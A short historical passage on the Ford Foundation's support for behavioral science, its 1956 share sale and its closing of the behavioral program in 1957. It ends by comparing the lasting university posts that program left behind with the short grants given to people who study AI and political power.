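Ford helped spread the behavioral approach, but Ford's influence had limits. Universities kept separate departments of political science, sociology and psychology, and no unified science of behavior replaced them. In 1969 David Easton, another prominent behavioralist, used his presidential address to the American Political Science Association to describe a revolt against the approach. With the country divided over Vietnam and race, younger scholars wanted research that dealt with the crisis.

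In January 1956 the Ford Foundation, which owned most of the Ford Motor Company, sold over $600 million of its shares in the company, then the largest stock market flotation in history. It had just promised about $500 million to private colleges, hospitals and medical schools. The foundation still closed its behavioral program in 1957.

Much of what Ford funded survived because it was in universities. Professors kept their posts when the grants ended, and the center for advanced study that Ford founded near Stanford in 1954 still gives scholars a year to think and write. Longview's typical career grant, by contrast, lasts about three months. Many people who study AI and political power work at small nonprofits that would have to lay them off if donors stopped giving.
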